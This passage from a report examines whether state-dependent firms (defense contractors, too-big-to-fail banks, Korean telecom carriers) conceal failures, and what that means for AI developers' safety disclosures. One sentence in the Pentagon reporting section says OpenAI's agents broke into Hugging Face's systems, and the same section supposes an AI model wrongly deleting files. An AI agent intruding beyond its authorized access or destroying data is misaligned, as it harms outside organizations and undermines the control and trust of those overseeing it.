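The AI firms' deals also involve less of this auditing. The Defense Department signed its 2025 deal with OpenAI as a fixed-amount "other transaction agreement", which falls outside the normal procurement rules. Ordinary purchases of commercial products are also exempt from most of the cost rules. Samuels's results therefore give little reason to expect that Pentagon money has made AI developers more open.

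### What contractors must report, and who reads it

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contractor Business Ethics Compliance Program and Disclosure Requirements* (2008) requires contractors to tell the government about certain federal crimes, violations of the civil False Claims Act (the main law against cheating the government) and significant overpayments. If an owner or senior manager knowingly fails to report in time, the government can suspend the company or bar it from new contracts.

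The current contract clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), requires a company to report "credible evidence" that one of its employees, agents or subcontractors committed fraud, bribery or a similar offense connected with the contract. The company must write to the agency's inspector general, who investigates misconduct, and send a copy to the contracting officer, who manages the contract. FindLaw's *Agency Office of the Inspector General* (2019) lists the Contractor Disclosure Program as the address for letters to the Pentagon.

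A favored firm therefore cannot tell investigators about a fraud without also telling its buyers. The previous section's example suggests that this could discourage reporting if the buyers hold the report against the firm. But buyers who never saw the report could not protect themselves from the next fraud.

The clause also requires larger contractors to look for misconduct through measures such as audits and an anonymous hotline. Companies selling commercial products or services don't have to set up this system, though they must still report offenses they learn about. The whole clause is about dishonesty, so if an AI model sold to the Pentagon wrongly deletes files, its developer doesn't have to report it under this rule unless somebody lied about the model or billed for it falsely.

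The Pentagon's cyber clause comes closer to a duty to report failures. *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting (2024)* requires contractors to report a cyber incident to the Defense Department within 72 hours of discovering it. Cyber incidents include actions with a "potentially adverse effect" on a system or its data, so contractors must report some near-misses. They must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and let the department examine them if it asks.

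The clause covers only unclassified systems that hold protected defense information and incidents that impair certain critical support for the armed forces. A developer would have to report if its agent got into one of the developer's own servers holding such information. If the agent broke into an unrelated company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the clause would usually not apply. Pentagon rules extend the cyber reporting duty to other transaction agreements, but the fraud clause applies to those agreements only if the parties include a similar term.

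Section 13(b) of the Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to keep accurate books and maintain internal accounting controls. A third provision, paragraph (3) of that section (reproduced by FindLaw), lifts this duty in matters of national security when a company acts on a specific written directive from an agency head who has presidential authority to issue it. *Proposed Amendatory Language (S. 305)* (1977), a draft held by the SEC Historical Society, would have limited the exemption to cases where compliance was likely to reveal classified information. Congress dropped that limit and required the presidential authority instead.

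The exemption is narrow and does not excuse a company from the laws against misleading investors. Each directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send a yearly summary to the congressional intelligence committees. Still, an investor reading the company's accounts could not tell that a directive existed.

| Provision | What the contractor must do | Who learns of it | Public access |
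|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud disclosure clause | Report credible evidence of fraud, bribery and similar offenses | Inspector general and contracting officer, and other federal agencies with jurisdiction | By freedom-of-information request, after the government notifies the firm |
| Pentagon cyber clause | Report incidents on covered systems within 72 hours | Defense Department, which may share with investigators, affected organizations and other defense firms | None by default |
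| Exchange Act, section 13(b)(3) | Nothing: it lifts a record-keeping duty | The agency, and the intelligence committees in summary | None |

Information that these rules call "confidential" can still be released later, and contractors seem to care about that possibility. *Proprietary Information Cost of Contracting with the Government* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines a 2019 Supreme Court decision, *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, that made it easier for agencies to withhold business information from freedom-of-information requests. After the decision, companies became more willing to bid for government contracts, especially those that required them to share more sensitive information. The study covers bidding, so it can't show whether firms also reported their failures more freely. It suggests that some companies would rather forgo government work than have their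 information released, and that stronger secrecy attracts them but limits what the public can learn.

One of the clearer cases of a contractor hiding a defect happened despite the duty to report. In November 2015 L-3 Communications agreed to pay $25.6 million over gun sights it had sold to the military and federal police. POGO's *Drawing a Bead on Contractor Misconduct* reports that the company and an executive admitted they knew the sights did not perform as promised in cold or humid conditions and did not tell the government for several years. L-3 disclosed the defect only after the FBI had found it. The government filed no criminal charges and did not suspend the company. About 7% of the more than 2,100 resolved cases that POGO had logged against large contractors by then were criminal prosecutions.

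### How often safety inspectors visit

Dependence can also affect regulators who buy nothing from the firm. *Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority* (Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi, 2026) compared Defense Department contracts with the workplace safety inspections that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chooses to make. Firms with fixed-price contracts received fewer of these inspections, and firms with cost-plus contracts received more.

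The researchers think inspectors treat the Pentagon's checks as a sign of a firm's reliability. Officials vet a fixed-price supplier thoroughly before signing and agree on its budget in advance, so the safety agency worries less about it. Suppliers on cost-plus contracts have more freedom, and inspectors are more suspicious of them. If so, approval by one part of the government can lower a firm's chance of being inspected by another, without anyone deciding to protect it.

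Together with the findings of Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, this suggests that a fraud accusation might lead to fewer safety inspections, because agencies respond to such accusations by moving firms to fixed-price contracts, and firms with those contracts are inspected less often. Nobody has tested this, and the accusation itself might make inspectors warier.

Government records are too incomplete to settle much about contractors' safety. *Defense Contracting* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 192 selected companies with defense contracts in manufacturing or construction. Inspectors had visited 106 of them over the previous five years and cited 83, including 52 for serious violations. The auditors couldn't tell whether any of the violations happened on defense work, because OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, didn't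 record it. OSHA also didn't consistently record company identification numbers, which made it hard to match inspections to contracts.

The GAO also recommended that the Pentagon explore rating contractors' safety in dangerous industries such as shipbuilding. The Pentagon finished its review in early 2020 and concluded that new requirements outside construction would run against the deregulatory policy of the time. It therefore chose not to collect information that might have counted against its suppliers.

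### What Boeing kept from the aviation regulator

The best-documented case of a major defense contractor concealing a safety problem involved a civilian airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing was the Pentagon's second-largest supplier in 2018, with $29.8 billion in contracts. It developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus, and the plane's larger engines changed how it handled. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots.

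Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds, including those just after takeoff. At the time, a group within the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was deciding how much training pilots would need to move from the older 737. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep that training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time.

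In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had learned of the extension and had not told the training group. One of them, Mark Forkner, wrote to a colleague in November 2016 that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", because he had earlier described the software to the FAA without knowing about the extension. He did not correct the mistake. The FAA removed MCAS from its training report, and U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials omitted it.

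Other Boeing employees had described the wider use of MCAS to a different group at the FAA, which judged whether the aircraft was fit to fly. The agency therefore had the information, but the group that most needed it did not. A rule that counts telling any part of the government as disclosure would miss this kind of concealment.

The training group learned the truth after a new 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia after a similar malfunction, killing 157. Regulators worldwide then grounded the aircraft. Boeing had given Forkner's messages to the Justice Department that February, but the FAA did not get them until October, and its administrator demanded an explanation.

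Boeing's dependence on the Pentagon does not explain why the pilots kept quiet. They deceived a civilian regulator about a civilian product, and competition with Airbus and the promise to Southwest gave them enough motive. The case also shows the limits of the financial evidence. Pentagon auditors had examined Boeing's costs for decades, and whatever effect this had on its accounts, it did not make the company open with the FAA. The MAX deception also would not have appeared in data on procurement fraud, because Boeing had not deceived a government buyer.

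The government's dependence on Boeing may have mattered more when prosecutors decided how to punish the company. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with the terms of their agreement. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines. The department noted that Boeing had not reported the offense voluntarily and had been slow to cooperate for the first six months. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Forkner, the only person prosecutors charged.

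In January 2024, days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew off a MAX in flight. The Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance program. Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A conviction could have put its government contracts at risk, although the Pentagon could have waived the consequences. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because he objected to its process for choosing an outside monitor.

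In March 2025 President Trump announced that Boeing would build the F-47, the Air Force's next fighter. Two months later the Justice Department offered to drop its case against Boeing if the company paid or invested more than $1.1 billion, including money for the victims' families and for its own safety programs. The department said the outcome of a trial was uncertain, a reasonable concern after Forkner's acquittal. No public evidence shows that the fighter contract influenced the offer.

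The victims' families objected. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that the agreement did not provide the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no legal power to refuse the government's request.

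## Do banks thought too big to fail hide more of their problems?

Governments protect weapons makers because they need the weapons, but they protect large banks because one bank's failure can ruin others that have lent to it. In 1984, after regulators rescued Continental Illinois, the seventh-largest American bank, the official in charge of national banks told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest fail. A congressman called such banks "too big to fail", which became the common term for them.

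Openness is easier to check in banks than in weapons makers. A bank that hides bad loans usually has to admit them when the borrowers default, so researchers can later compare what it reported with what it lost.

### How a guarantee might make a bank less open

A bank lends out money it borrows from depositors and investors. Deposit insurance protects American savers up to $250,000, but larger depositors, bondholders and other banks can lose money if the bank fails. So they have reason to watch it, and if it takes too many risks, they can charge it more interest or withdraw their money. Economists call this pressure market discipline.

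An implicit guarantee could weaken the pressure on banks to disclose. Creditors who expect the state to repay them worry less about a bank's risks, so they have less use for information about those risks and stop penalizing banks that provide little. Banks then gain less from disclosure and may publish less. Similarly, Grossman's apple buyers would pay full price for an unlabeled box if someone had promised to refund them for missing apples.

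There is good evidence that creditors worry less about banks they expect the government to rescue. Duffie describes how, before 2008, creditors competed to lend to the largest financial firms at very low rates because they seemed to believe that the government would not let those firms fail. *Market Discipline, Disclosure and Moral Hazard in Banking* (Nier and Baumann, 2003) cites earlier research on bonds that a failing bank repays only after most of its other debts. Riskier banks paid more interest on these bonds, but only where the rating agency Fitch did not think a government rescue very likely.

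Creditors of the biggest banks also seem to mind less when information is poor. Nguyen (2021), in *Bank financial reporting opacity and uninsured deposit financing*, measured how long American commercial banks delayed recording losses on loans that were going bad between 1994 and 2013. Banks that delayed more attracted fewer uninsured deposits, but the link was weaker at banks thought too big to fail and absent among the largest quarter of banks. *Bank Financial Restatements and Market Discipline* (2018) similarly found that depositors withdraw money after a bank corrects its published accounts, but less of it from larger banks. A guarantee would explain both results, but so would the simpler possibility that companies keep deposits at big banks because they need their services.

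It is much harder to show that protected banks then publish less. Nier and Baumann studied a related but different question, whether banks that disclose more hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. They scored 729 listed banks in 32 countries from 1993 to 2000 on how many of 18 kinds of information about risk their accounts contained. Banks that disclosed more generally did hold more capital. A bank that published everything on the list would hold about 2.4 percentage points more than one that published nothing, compared with an average of 10.5%.

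The result depended on how likely Fitch thought a rescue was. Among the 102 banks it thought unlikely to get one, full disclosure was associated with nearly 7 points more capital. Among the 66 it thought likely to get one, full disclosure was associated with almost 3 points less. Banks that disclosed fully also had fewer bad loans in both groups, but the difference was several times larger where a rescue was unlikely.

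So disclosure does less to restrain a bank that expects a rescue, but the theory doesn't clearly predict that such a bank will disclose less. If creditors don't react to information, the bank neither gains by publishing good news nor loses by publishing bad news. Its choice then depends on something else, such as a regulator's rules or a manager's bonus.

The data are also less reliable than the precise figures suggest. Nier and Baumann used a statistical prediction of each bank's disclosure, based partly on its country, instead of its actual disclosure score. Fitch rated every American bank in their sample as unlikely to be rescued. But research summarized in the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) found that market prices before 2008 implied about a 95% chance of rescue for the largest American banks.

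One study examined how protection changes a bank's own reporting, and its result goes against the theory. In October 2008 Congress raised the limit on deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 per account. *Deposit Insurance and Discretion in Loan Loss Provisioning* (Pugachev, Robin and colleagues, 2025) compared banks that gained coverage with Massachusetts savings and cooperative banks, whose depositors already had full insurance from state-run schemes. The banks that gained coverage began setting aside more money for bad loans than a statistical model predicted, which made their accounts look worse. The change was largest at banks that were adding risk and at those that regulators had most reason to watch.

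The financial crisis hit in the same months and may have affected the two groups differently, though the researchers matched banks to reduce this problem. They offer the plausible explanation that an insurer has more reason to inspect a bank when it would owe more if the bank failed. An implicit guarantee might not have this effect, because no agency has agreed to pay and so none is responsible for monitoring the bank.

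### When German savings banks lost their guarantees

The best evidence about guarantees themselves comes from Germany, where state guarantees for savings banks ended for reasons unrelated to a crisis. The guarantees had long covered these banks, which are small lenders owned by local governments. Private banks complained that this was unfair, and in July 2001 the European Union made Germany phase the guarantees out.

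Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, followed the savings banks and their business borrowers from 1996 to 2006. After the decision, the banks dropped their riskiest borrowers and cut the average loan by 17.2%. They charged the remaining customers about half a percentage point more, though these customers were safer. The savings banks that had taken the most risk under the guarantee changed the most. Other German banks, which had never had the guarantee, became riskier over the same years.

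Gropp and colleagues think creditors forced the change. The extra interest that investors wanted for holding savings banks' bonds rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points around the decision, and it barely moved for other banks. The rise is small, and it isn't obvious why it happened, since the bonds were already trading before the decision and the phase-out left older debts guaranteed.

*Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* reaches the opposite conclusion about the same reform. It attributes the savings banks' higher costs to the Landesbanken, regional state banks in the same network, which lost their own guarantees and passed on the expense. It also finds that savings banks took more risk afterwards because their business had become less valuable, leaving them with less to lose.

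The two accounts may differ because they measure risk differently, and the dispute is unresolved. It matters less for the question of openness, because neither account covers whether the savings banks told depositors or regulators more after the guarantee ended. A bank that stops lending to weak borrowers will have fewer bad loans to report, so it would look less troubled without being more candid.

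### What banks concealed in 2007 and 2008

By early 2007 many Americans with weak credit were falling behind on their mortgages, called subprime loans, and investors wanted to know which banks would bear the losses. *Accounting for Financial Stability* (Bischof, Laux and Leuz, 2020) examines the filings of ten American and ten European banks that mattered in the crisis because of their size, connections or the way they failed. Only BNP Paribas and JP Morgan gave even basic information about their subprime exposure in their annual reports for 2006. The other eighteen disclosed nothing specific until September 2007, after several lenders had failed.

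When banks did disclose, they often had to correct themselves. Merrill Lynch announced $4.5 billion in losses on October 5, 2007, and raised the figure to $7.9 billion less than three weeks later. It put its remaining subprime exposure at $5.7 billion after subtracting hedges (contracts meant to cover the losses). Three months later it gave the figure before hedges, $46 billion, because it had begun to doubt that the hedges would pay. The German bank IKB called its exposure "insignificant" on July 20, 2007, issued a profit warning ten days later, and needed a rescue on August 1.

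Regulators got vague answers too. On August 1, 2007, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, asked Lehman Brothers about its subprime business. Lehman answered that a material loss was a remote possibility, and the SEC closed the matter in September, a year before Lehman went bankrupt.

Banks may have kept quiet because they feared a run, in which creditors all demand their money at once. Even a solvent bank can fail this way, since it has lent most of the money out. Bischof and colleagues also suggest that regulators may have enforced disclosure rules leniently because they feared runs. But the researchers found little sign of panic when banks revealed their exposure. The price of insurance against the ten American banks' default hardly moved on average, and it moved much more on days of other bad news, such as the Federal Reserve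 chairman's warning about subprime losses. Investors had mostly guessed the banks' exposure already. Bischof and colleagues acknowledge that earlier disclosures might have caused a bigger shock.

Their evidence on loan losses is more useful for separating the fear of runs from other motives. By early 2009, when American banks published their accounts for 2008, the government had rescued the banking system and guaranteed much of its debt, so a run was less likely. Even so, analysts expected the typical large bank to lose about three times what it had set aside. The banks' actual losses over the next three years came close to those forecasts.

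Accounting rules explain part of the gap, because they required banks to record only losses that had probably already occurred. Banks could still have described expected losses elsewhere in their filings, but very few did. The European Central Bank later checked the loan books of the large banks it was about to supervise and found that many had overvalued their loans even under the existing rules. Banks with little spare capital had overvalued their loans more.

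This suggests that capital requirements are one reason banks conceal losses. A bank that admits losses has less capital on paper, and if its capital falls below the legal minimum, regulators can restrict or close it. Protected and unprotected banks share this motive. In the wider sample of 237 American banks, expected losses were about five times what the banks had set aside, a worse ratio than at the largest banks. The researchers had to use rougher forecasts for the smaller banks, so the comparison is loose, but it doesn't support the idea that the biggest banks hid the most.

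Regulators can weaken this motive by leaving certain losses out of the capital calculation. Bischof and colleagues studied such rules for losses on bonds and similar assets, and found that banks under them were less inclined to respond to losses by cutting dividends or raising new capital. Relief that makes it easier for banks to report losses honestly can therefore also make it easier for them to leave the problem alone.

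### Regulators who prefer not to know

It can suit a regulator for a bank to hide its problems. Gallemore (2022), in *Bank financial reporting opacity and regulatory intervention*, found that during the 2007–09 crisis, American commercial banks that delayed recording expected loan losses were less likely to be closed or face a severe enforcement action. Chicago Booth, the business school where Gallemore worked, puts the difference at 10%.

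Gallemore thinks regulators knew about the banks' problems despite the slow reporting, since they have examiners and private data, and used the slow reporting to avoid pressure to close the banks. If a bank's accounts look acceptable, depositors and journalists are less likely to ask why nobody has closed it, and the regulator can wait and hope that it recovers. Bushman (2016) argues more generally that transparency limits forbearance because it lets investors press supervisors to act.

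Gallemore distinguishes forbearance from too big to fail, since regulators can go easy on a bank of any size. In the 1980s they tolerated hundreds of insolvent savings and loan associations, nearly all small. The evidence is a correlation, which may exist because some regulators were more lenient about both accounting and enforcement.

In Japan in the 1990s, after share and land prices collapsed, many companies could no longer repay their banks. A bank could avoid reporting a loan as bad by lending the company enough new money to pay the interest on it. This is known as evergreening. In *Unnatural Selection*, Peek and Rosengren (2003) matched individual banks to the companies they lent to and found that companies in poor financial condition were far more likely to get additional credit. Banks close to their minimum capital were the most likely to lend to the weakest companies.

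Peek and Rosengren tested whether banks were backing companies they knew would recover. From 1996 to 1998, shares of companies whose total loans had increased did about 2.4 percentage points worse over the following year than shares of other companies. The gap was more than 3 points when the main bank, which knew the company best, had increased its loans.

The banks could not have done this on such a scale without the government's tolerance. Officials faced a growing budget deficit and voters who were tired of paying for bank rescues, and lax accounting let them avoid both the failures and the cost of rescues. The state's soft budget constraint on the banks thus extended to their borrowers. Concealment also did harm by directing credit to failing companies while the economy stagnated.

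### Secrets that the state keeps

US law forbids banks to reveal some of the most important information about themselves. Bank examiners, who inspect banks' books and management, give each bank a score from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). The score belongs to the regulator, and in 2005, when insurers were asking banks for their scores before selling liability cover to directors, the agencies warned banks that sharing them could be a crime.

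Regulators defend this secrecy by arguing that banks speak more freely to examiners who won't publish what they hear, and that a published rating of 4 or 5 might start a run. The drawback became clear in March 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve's review later showed that the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024) argues that outsiders might have raised the alarm earlier if they had known more about the bank's position. Perhaps so, but the bank's public filings already showed huge paper losses on its bonds and few people acted on them, though depositors could not have known about the warnings.

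The Federal Reserve also fought to keep secret the names of banks that borrowed from it in the 2008 crisis. Bloomberg News asked for the names, and the Fed refused, arguing that people would take an emergency loan as a sign of weakness and pull out their money. Bloomberg sued and won in 2009 and again on appeal in 2010. The Fed then gave up, but an association of large banks asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and it declined in March 2011.

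The Fed then released about 29,000 pages. Bloomberg's reporters found that Bank of America owed the Fed $86 billion on the day in November 2008 when its chief executive told shareholders it was one of the strongest and most stable big banks in the world. Congress now requires the Fed to name borrowers about two years after an ordinary emergency loan, and a year after it closes a special program.

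Officials can also encourage concealment without ordering it, as the Barclays case suggests. LIBOR was a set of interest rates used to price loans and other contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Each day a panel of banks reported what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks, and a high figure suggested that others doubted the bank's health. During the crisis Barclays reported figures that were too low so as not to look weak. (Its traders had also been nudging the rates for profit since 2005.)

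In April 2008 a Barclays employee admitted to an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that the bank's LIBOR figures were not honest. The New York Fed raised its concerns about LIBOR with other American officials and the Bank of England, but the public did not learn of the call until 2012. On October 29, 2008, two weeks after the British government announced rescues of two of Barclays's rivals, Paul Tucker of the Bank of England called Bob Diamond, who ran Barclays's investment bank. According to Diamond's note, Tucker said senior people in government were asking why Barclays's rates were so high, and that the rates did not always need to be so high. Another Barclays executive took this as an instruction and had staff lower the LIBOR figures.

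Tucker denied giving any instruction, and the British regulator concluded that Barclays had misunderstood him. Barclays paid about $450 million in 2012 to settle the case. If the regulator was right, the case is more worrying, because a firm that depends on official goodwill may act on what it thinks officials want, even without an instruction.

### HSBC and the fear of prosecuting a large bank

In December 2012 HSBC, a British bank and one of the world's largest, admitted that its American business had lacked effective controls against money laundering. Drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through that business. HSBC had also broken American sanctions, in part by leaving the names of customers from countries such as Iran out of payment messages so that the payments would go through.

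HSBC agreed to pay $1.92 billion, roughly a tenth of that year's pre-tax profit. The Justice Department filed criminal charges but agreed to drop them after five years if the bank improved its controls under an outside monitor. Prosecutors charged no employees. Lanny Breuer, who led the department's criminal division, explained that if HSBC had been convicted, it would probably have lost its American banking license, and the wider banking system would have been threatened. The department also gave the bank credit for replacing its senior managers and spending heavily on compliance.

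In March 2013 Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, though he later said that no bank was too big to charge. In July 2016 the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee published internal records on the decision not to prosecute. They reported that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution, and that department leaders, including Holder, had overruled it because they feared a global financial disaster. They also found that Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had written to American officials to warn of that danger.

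The report came from one party's staff in an election year, but Breuer had already given much the same reason in public. Size did soften HSBC's punishment, though the fear behind the decision may have been exaggerated. In 2014 BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking American sanctions and paid almost $9 billion, and regulators let it keep its license. The bank survived and no panic followed.

HSBC's regulator had also been slow to act. A Senate investigation in 2012 found that examiners had recorded more than 80 problems with the bank's anti-laundering controls over about five years before their agency took formal action. Examiners' findings are confidential, so customers and shareholders could not have known about them. After the settlement, the outside monitor's report on HSBC's progress also stayed secret. A federal judge ordered its release in 2016, but the bank and the Justice Department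 appealed and won in 2017.

HSBC's size reduced the penalty for hiding a failure, and confidential supervision reduced the chance of discovery. The case can't show whether HSBC's managers counted on either.

### Publishing stress tests and making creditors pay

In 2009 American regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest banks would lose in a deep recession, an exercise known as a stress test, and published the results for each bank. Ten of the banks needed a combined $75 billion or so in additional capital.

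The publication seems to have helped. Bischof and colleagues describe analysts combining the published lists of loans and other assets with their own estimates of default rates to work out which banks were sound. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the New York Fed found that investors had mostly predicted which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with larger shortfalls than investors expected lost market value. European evidence suggests that publication by regulators can also prompt firms to disclose more themselves. After European regulators published banks' holdings of government debt, the banks that had taken part in the tests volunteered more about those holdings in their own reports.

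The Treasury promised to supply capital to any bank in the American tests that could not raise it elsewhere. This support made it safer to publish the results, much as the developer in the earlier example disclosed more readily when the state absorbed part of its loss. The results also have to be believable. European regulators passed two large Irish banks in July 2010 that needed more rescue money within months, and in 2011 they passed the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which collapsed that October.

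More disclosure does not always make a bank safer. Koenig, Laux and Pothier, in *The leverage effect of bank disclosures*, argue that disclosure can make it cheaper for a bank to borrow short-term from uninsured lenders. The bank then borrows more, and because those lenders can withdraw their money first, the deposit insurer bears more of the loss.

Another remedy is to make creditors pay when a bank fails. After the crisis the United States, the European Union and others gave regulators new powers to wind up a large bank and impose losses on its shareholders and bondholders. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) used the prices of debt, shares and options at six of the largest American banks to estimate how likely investors thought it was that the government would let an insolvent bank's creditors take losses. That probability rose from about 5% before the crisis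 to about 10% after it, and later to as much as 20%. For the same risk of insolvency, the biggest banks now pay roughly 170% more to borrow from large investors.

These creditors therefore have more reason to ask questions than they did in 2007, although they still think a rescue is far more likely than not. Berndt and colleagues did not study whether the banks have become more open in response. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 may have revived creditors' hopes of a rescue. The government protected all of its depositors, including those far above the insurance limit, although hardly anyone had considered the bank too big to fail.

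### Why AI developers are different

Bad news can destroy a bank in two days, but not an AI developer, whose money comes mainly from shareholders, customers and business partners, who cannot all demand it back overnight. Companies that stop trusting a model can cancel their contracts, but the developer's losses build up over months. The main public argument for keeping banks' troubles secret, that publicity might destroy a sound firm, is therefore much weaker for AI. Officials who let a developer stay silent about a safety failure would need a different reason, such as giving it time to fix a flaw that attackers could use.

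A guarantee would also do less to encourage disclosure by an AI developer than by a bank. Protection against runs can make a bank more willing to admit losses, but AI developers don't face runs. The harm from weaker creditor scrutiny would probably be smaller too. If lenders expect the state to rescue OpenAI, as Leicht argues, they may look less closely at its finances, but they already had little reason to look at its safety failures, except those that threaten revenue. Customers, victims and regulators matter more for safety disclosure, and a financial guarantee does not directly change what they want to know.

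The record of loan losses is nonetheless discouraging, because banks understated them despite accounting rules, auditors and examiners with a legal right to see every loan. American AI developers have no such examiners, and the outside assessors now working inside some of them are there by agreement with the firm. Bad loans are also exposed when borrowers default, but most near-misses at AI firms never come to light.

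## Do state-backed telecoms and other state-connected firms conceal failures?

Phone networks and AI systems can both fail without customers noticing. A hacker may go undetected in a network for years, so the public depends on the carrier to look for intruders and disclose them. Governments have also favored carriers in more ways than they have favored most companies, by owning them, shielding them from competition and relying on them for wiretaps.

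South Korea allows a rare comparison of carriers with different ties to the state. KT grew out of a government ministry, while SK Telecom and LG Uplus belong to private conglomerates. All three are subject to the same laws and regulators, and in 2025 the public learned that hackers had broken into all of them.

### What the Korean carriers knew and when they reported it

Korean law requires companies to report a hack to the government immediately, and since 2024 within 24 hours. SK Telecom was the first to break this rule. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SKT ordered to waive termination fees over data breach* (2025) reports that hackers entered SK Telecom's network in August 2021. When a server restarted abnormally in February 2022, the company handled the problem itself and told nobody. It checked only one of the server's six logs, and the other five could have shown that the hackers had reached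 the system that stores subscribers' data.

In April 2025 hackers stole data on more than 23 million SK Telecom users, including the keys SIM cards use to prove a customer's identity. SK Telecom noticed the intrusion on April 18. Its chief executive admitted to parliament that the company had missed the legal deadline for reporting the breach, according to MLex's *South Korea's SK Telecom apologizes for data breach, admits missing reporting deadline* (2025).

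KT hid more. Between March and July 2024, KT found malware on 41 servers (it first said 43), deleted the malware and did not tell the government. Some of the servers held customers' names and phone numbers. After the SK Telecom theft, officials searched the other carriers for the same malware but found none at KT because the company had already deleted it. The Asia Business Daily's *KT Knew of 43 Malware-Infected Servers but Failed to Report* reports that investigators later uncovered the infections from traces left by antivirus software. The privacy regulator, the PIPC (2026), found that KT had also deleted logs from ten servers while checking them for malware in April 2025. Investigators counted 94 infected servers in total, some infected as early as April 2022, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't urges KT to waive contract termination fees over hacking incident* (2025).

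In July 2025 an outside hacker warned the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which receives reports of hacks, that someone had broken into KT and LG Uplus. KISA asked the companies to check. KT replied several times that it had found no intrusion, and in the first half of August it scrapped eight servers. On December 1, 2026, police referred KT's former head of information security and a team leader to prosecutors, accusing them of obstructing officials and destroying evidence. The two men deny this and say they were retiring an old system on schedule. 홍 (2026) reports in *KT 해킹 조사 방해 의혹…서버 고의 폐기 혐의 전직 간부 2명 송치* that police found no proof that anyone more senior took part.

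KT was slow to report a hack even when customers were losing money. On September 1, 2025, police told it about unauthorized charges to customers' phone accounts, and it reported the hack a week later. Thieves had copied the credentials of a femtocell, a small base station that KT installs in homes, and used their own device to intercept payment codes. They took about 240 million won ($170,000) from 368 people.

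LG Uplus received the same warning as KT. On July 31 it scrapped a server that managed staff accounts. The company says this was a planned replacement and the server was unrelated to the hack, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus Faces Cover-Up Allegations Over Server Disposal After Hacking Suspicions*. In August it told the government it had no evidence of a breach. That month it also reinstalled the operating systems of two other servers, although KISA had asked it to preserve its data.

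In October 2025, LG Uplus's chief executive told parliament that the company would report the incident after all. He said it had understood that a report was due only after a company confirmed a breach (The Korea Times, 2025). On that reading, a company that avoids confirming a breach never has to report one. A year later, KISA told parliament that it could not investigate further because the original data no longer existed (최, 2026, *LGU+, 침해 조사 중 서버 OS 재설치⋯KISA "원본 미확보로 조사 어려워*). Police were still investigating LG Uplus in December 2026 (뉴스웨이, 2026, *'서버 폐기' KT 前 직원 송치에···LGU+도 촉각*).

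| Carrier | Tie to the state | When it knew | What it reported | Consequences by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT | Former state monopoly, privatized in 2002 | March 2024 | Nothing about the 2024 malware until investigators uncovered it | 54 billion won fine over the femtocells, fee waiver, two former managers sent to prosecutors |
| SK Telecom | Former KT subsidiary, part of the SK group since 1994 | February 2022 | Nothing about the 2022 incident; the 2025 intrusion, late | 134.8 billion won fine, fee waiver |
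| LG Uplus | Always private | July 2025, from KISA's warning | The suspected breach, three months after the warning | Police investigation |

The fee waivers let customers leave without paying the usual penalty for ending a contract early.

### Do KT's state ties explain its silence?

KT kept ties to the state after privatization. Two of its former chairmen were reputed to be allies of the presidents then in office, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Koo Hyun-mo, Internal CEO After 12 Years*. The National Pension Service, a public fund, was KT's largest shareholder for years. It held about 10% of the shares and represented the government's position when KT chose its chief executive and outside directors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT with Strengthened Major Shareholders and Outside Directors, Growing Concerns*. Managers who owe their jobs to officials may well avoid embarrassing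 them.

State ownership is different from state favoritism, however. A government may strictly regulate a company it partly owns, and it can favor one in which it owns nothing. KT's cover-up also began as the state's formal influence was shrinking. In March 2024, the month KT found the malware, the pension fund sold enough shares to make Hyundai Motor Group the largest shareholder, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT's Largest Shareholder Shifts from National Pension Service to Hyundai Motor*.

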